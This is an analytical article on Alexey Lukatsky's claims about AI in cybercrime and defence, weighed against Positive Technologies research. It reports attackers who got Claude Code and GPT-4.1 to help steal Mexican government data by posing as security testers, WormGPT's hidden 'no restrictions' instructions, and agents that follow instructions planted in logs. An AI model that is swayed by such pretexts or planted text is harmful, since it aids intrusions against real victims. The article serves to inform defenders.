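He blamed part of the problem on a shortage of targeted public-service advertising. That is plausible, since students looking for work and pensioners with savings probably hear different lies and need different warnings. He also mentioned "Antifraud 2.0", a bill that he said provides for sharing information and coordinating action against fraud. RT described him only as an information security expert, without naming his employer, Positive Technologies. The omission matters little here, because people can heed a warning about fraudsters without buying anything from the company.

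## How did AI enter his commentary, and what does he say about it?

Lukatsky's earliest dated comment on AI in the sources consulted is a single sentence in someone else's article. It dates from February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT was released. It is probably not his first, since intrusion detection, the subject of his 2003 book, has long used programs that learn from data.

He said that, according to Positive Technologies' research, criminals were using AI more and more, "forcing cybersecurity professionals to adopt these technologies for protection". He cited no other evidence and gave no example. The sources consulted contain no later comment by him on AI, and none from any date on the security of AI systems, regulation, AI acting against its developers' intentions or catastrophic risk.

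### The Security MEA article

His sentence appears in *AI Reshaping the Future of Cybersecurity Professionals*, a feature on the trade news site Security MEA. According to *Alexey Lukatsky*, the site's index page for articles tagged with his name, a staff reporter wrote the feature and it came out on 10 February 2025. The page also lists a July 2024 article about the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers, so the site probably uses the tag for anything that features him.

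The reporter quoted eight people, all from technology or security companies, and described Lukatsky as a managing director of Positive Technologies and a business consultant. Immediately after Lukatsky's sentence, the reporter described evasive malware, convincing phishing messages (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and deepfakes, and predicted a constant arms race. It is unclear whether Lukatsky agrees.

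On jobs, Lukatsky said only that security specialists would have to adopt AI. He didn't say which tasks it would take over or whether companies would need fewer people. Others in the article said more. Roland Daccache of CrowdStrike expected AI to cut hours of mundane work to minutes. Ilyas Mohammed of AmiViz thought it would free specialists for strategic work, such as studying likely attackers and managing risk before an attack. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust said specialists would need to be able to tell whether someone had tampered with an AI model.

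None of the others disputed his claims, and Oleg Ishanov of Acronis nearly repeated them, saying that attackers' use of AI would require faster adoption of new tools. Their agreement is weak evidence because most of their employers, like his, sell such tools.

### Are criminals using AI more?

Security MEA doesn't identify the research Lukatsky had in mind. One candidate is a Positive Technologies report that TahawulTech's *Positive Technologies* summarised. The company's researchers reviewed MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques based on real attacks, such as spreading malware on USB sticks to get into a network. They found that criminals had used AI for 5% of the techniques, and that its use was proven feasible for another 17%.

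Figures for a single moment can't show an increase. The report also mentioned that phishing attacks rose by 1,265% in the year after GPT-4 came out. But the rise may have had other causes, and the figure doesn't show how many of the phishing messages AI wrote.

Positive Technologies has since repeated the exercise with the same method in *ИИ в 2026* ("AI in 2026"), which is a much better test of his claim.

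| Share of attack techniques | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals have used AI at least once in a real attack | 5% | 10% |
| Researchers have shown that AI could be used | 17% | 26% |
| AI might help later, but serious obstacles remain | about 37% | about 25% |
| Total where AI might eventually help | 59% | 62% |

The total barely moved. What changed is that many techniques went from speculation to demonstration, and some from demonstration to use.

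The doubling in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks. A technique qualifies after one known case and has no obvious way to drop out, so the share would tend to rise even if criminals tried AI once and gave up on it. The catalogue also gained a technique in March 2026, "Generate Content", whose description deals largely with AI. The table counts kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how many attacks involve AI. Nobody has that number, since most victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, as Positive Technologies acknowledges.

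Even so, Lukatsky was probably right. The company also reports that criminals now routinely use AI to write phishing messages and malicious code, which was less common in 2024. In one case from late 2025 and early 2026, attackers got two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to help them by claiming to be running a legitimate security test. They used the models to gather information, find weaknesses and write code to exploit them, and stole hundreds of millions of records from Mexican government bodies.

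According to Positive Technologies, skilled groups, especially those engaged in espionage, have benefited most from AI so far. Their members understand each step of an attack, so they can use AI for what it does well and correct its mistakes. The company expected this to last for some years and didn't think AI would let a beginner carry out complex attacks straight away.

### Attacks by AI agents

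In the same report, the company called fully autonomous attacks hypothetical and said a person still had to direct the AI and do the parts it couldn't. Its own investigators soon found a case that made this assessment outdated.

On 2 November 2026, CNews' *Positive Technologies впервые расследовала кибератаку, полностью реализованную ИИ-агентами* ("Positive Technologies Has Investigated Its First Cyberattack Carried Out Entirely by AI Agents") described a successful attack on a Russian company. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools and acting on what it finds. The agents got in through a service exposed to the internet, gained access to more than ten machines, and ran dozens of scripts on several servers. About three hours after getting in, they took confidential information from critical internal systems.

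The investigators said AI agents had "presumably" done all of it, but the headline omitted "presumably". They cited the speed of the attack, the number of actions and some steps that looked illogical for a human. The illogical steps are the more interesting clue, because a person with well-prepared scripts can also work quickly. Together the three signs fit an agent better than a person at a keyboard, but they are weaker evidence about what happened beforehand, such as whether a person picked the victim and set the goal.

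The answer matters for the company's forecast about beginners. If agents can carry out an attack from the first break-in to the theft without help, the person who starts them needs far less skill than the Mexican attackers did. But a skilled group may have built and tested these agents first, in which case experts still have the advantage.

On the same day, Kaspersky, a rival of Positive Technologies, published an analysis of AI-automated attacks it had found on educational organisations in Latin America and Africa. It presented this as the first detailed technical analysis of a real attack of this kind. CNews tagged the story "CyberStrikeAI", the name of an openly available attack toolkit that Positive Technologies had already listed as a source of criminals' tools. Kaspersky also sells security products, so it isn't disinterested. But it has no reason to support a competitor's marketing,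 and its cases come from other continents, so the Russian attack is harder to dismiss as a one-off.

### Ordinary models sold as "hacker AI"

Criminals also exaggerate what their AI can do. In December 2026 Positive Technologies and the AI Talent Hub at ITMO University in St Petersburg published the first of a planned series of annual studies on AI and cybersecurity. According to Positive Technologies, about 50 authors spent several months studying what AI models can do and what criminals were selling on the darknet. CNews' *Positive Technologies и ИТМО* (2026) ("Positive Technologies and ITMO") reports that they found sellers passing off ordinary language models as "hacker AI".

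WormGPT, one such product, appeared in 2023 as a language model for criminals and got a lot of press. Positive Technologies describes how it worked, which a leak exposed in February 2026. It ran on Mistral-7B, a small, freely available model. The sellers had connected this to a collection of summarised news stories about cyberattacks and added hidden instructions telling the model that it had no restrictions. Several advertised features, including tools for scanning networks, didn't exist, and the product could only answer in text. Only 200 of the more than 4,000 accounts in the leak had a subscription.

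A count of darknet advertisements would therefore include many frauds, which makes it a poor measure of how fast criminals are adopting AI. This is a good reason to be careful with a word like "increasingly", but it isn't very reassuring, because criminals can use ordinary commercial models, as the attackers in Mexico did. Those models are much better than anything criminals could afford to train.

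For that reason, the company expects sellers to drop their supposed hacker models and instead offer ways around the safeguards of legitimate ones. Some criminals distrust legitimate models because the developers may identify them, and OpenAI and others regularly report misuse by particular groups. But WormGPT wasn't safe for its customers either, because they ended up in a leaked database.

### Does defence need AI in reply?

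Lukatsky's other claim, that attackers' use of AI forces defenders to adopt it, doesn't follow from the first. If an account also requires a physical security key, a stolen password is much less useful, whether a person or a language model wrote the phishing message used to steal it.

Evidence from his employer, Positive Technologies, partly counts against him here. The company concluded that most successful attacks involving AI depend on familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords, exposed services and outdated software. In its view, standard measures (prompt updates, strong credentials, a divided network and detection software on individual computers) could have dealt with the weaknesses in the Mexican systems. This fits Lukatsky's advice to get the basic settings right before buying expensive tools, which would include AI products.

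The case for AI is much stronger where the attacker gains speed. The company found that AI shortens the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the release of code that exploits it, so defenders have less time to install the update. They also have to notice any intruder who gets in. SecurityLab's *Мы запустили PT Naira* ("We Have Launched PT Naira"), a June 2026 post from the company's investor blog, says a large company receives 4,000 to 10,000 security alerts a day. If they arrive evenly, between 500 and 1,250 come in during a three-hour attack like the one in November. At two minutes each, opening them all would take 17 to 42 hours, so finishing within the three hours would take six to fourteen analysts doing nothing else.

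Most companies don't have them. According to the post, up to 63% of alerts go uninvestigated. Positive Technologies was advertising a remedy, PT Naira, an assistant based on large language models that gathers the information analysts need to investigate incidents. "Up to" may also mean that 63% is the worst case. But even if the figure were much lower, a fast intruder would still have plenty of opportunity.

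As an invented example, suppose the company also let a good assistant close alerts, and 5,000 alerts arrive in a day, of which five are real. The assistant correctly closes 95% of the false alerts and wrongly closes one in ten of the real ones.

| | Analysts alone, opening 37% at random | Assistant closes alerts first |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that analysts open | 1,850 | about 254 |
| Time at two minutes each | 62 hours | 8.5 hours |
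| Real alerts missed | about 3.2 a day | about 0.5 a day |

The assistant makes mistakes, but in this example the analysts miss far more because they run out of time. The result depends on the one-in-ten figure, which a buyer should ask the vendor to demonstrate on the buyer's own data. That figure could be much worse for a new kind of attack, and an intruder who knows the product can try to make their activity resemble the alerts it closes.

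AI can also add to defenders' work. Some software projects pay outsiders who report flaws, and in the months before the 2026 report these programmes received large numbers of AI-written reports, many of them worthless. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, announced the end of their programme in early 2026 for this reason. Positive Technologies says its own reward platform hasn't had the problem so far, although most of the people who hunt for flaws there are at least experimenting with AI.

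### Is defence behind?

The study with ITMO supports Lukatsky's sense of urgency. According to CNews, the researchers found that AI agents already take part in real attacks, while in defence AI still assists analysts more often than it makes decisions, and they concluded that defence is lagging.

This compares how much freedom each side gives its AI, which is a poor measure of who is winning. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a victim's server or wastes an hour on a dead end, but a defender whose agent wrongly disconnects the payment system has caused the damage the agent was meant to prevent. It may be sensible for the defender to keep a person in charge of such decisions, at least until the agent has a good record. But a person takes longer to decide, and three hours is not much time.

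Defence looks further along by another measure. An earlier Positive Technologies study, *Artificial intelligence can be used in cybersecurity tools to cover all phases*, examined MITRE D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive measures and counterpart to ATT&CK. It found that 28% of the measures already used AI and that products in development would soon cover another 27%. Criminals had used AI for only 10% of attack techniques by 2026. The two percentages aren't really comparable, though, because vendors advertise their AI while criminals hide theirs, and defensive products have no effect until customers install them.

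Slow installation seems to be a large part of the problem. Alexey Novikov, another managing director at Positive Technologies, said in TASS's *Positive Technologies predicts future battle between AI hackers, cyberdefenders* that the use of AI in defence was lagging, most noticeably in large corporations, because they take so long to introduce new products. He expected attacking and defending AI to fight each other directly in the future. If he is right about the delays, "forcing" is too strong a word for what Lukatsky described, because many companies feel the pressure and still haven't adopted the technology.

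Those that do adopt it take on a new risk. Positive Technologies points out that an AI agent assigned to investigate an attack can itself become a target. It reads logs, emails and files that the intruder may have written, and it may follow instructions planted in them. The company also reports that agents' own errors have caused security incidents, that criminals have begun to attack the supply chains agents depend on, and that employees leak data by using AI tools their employers don't control. A defender can reduce the danger by giving the agent read-only access, but then it can't stop a fast attack on its own.
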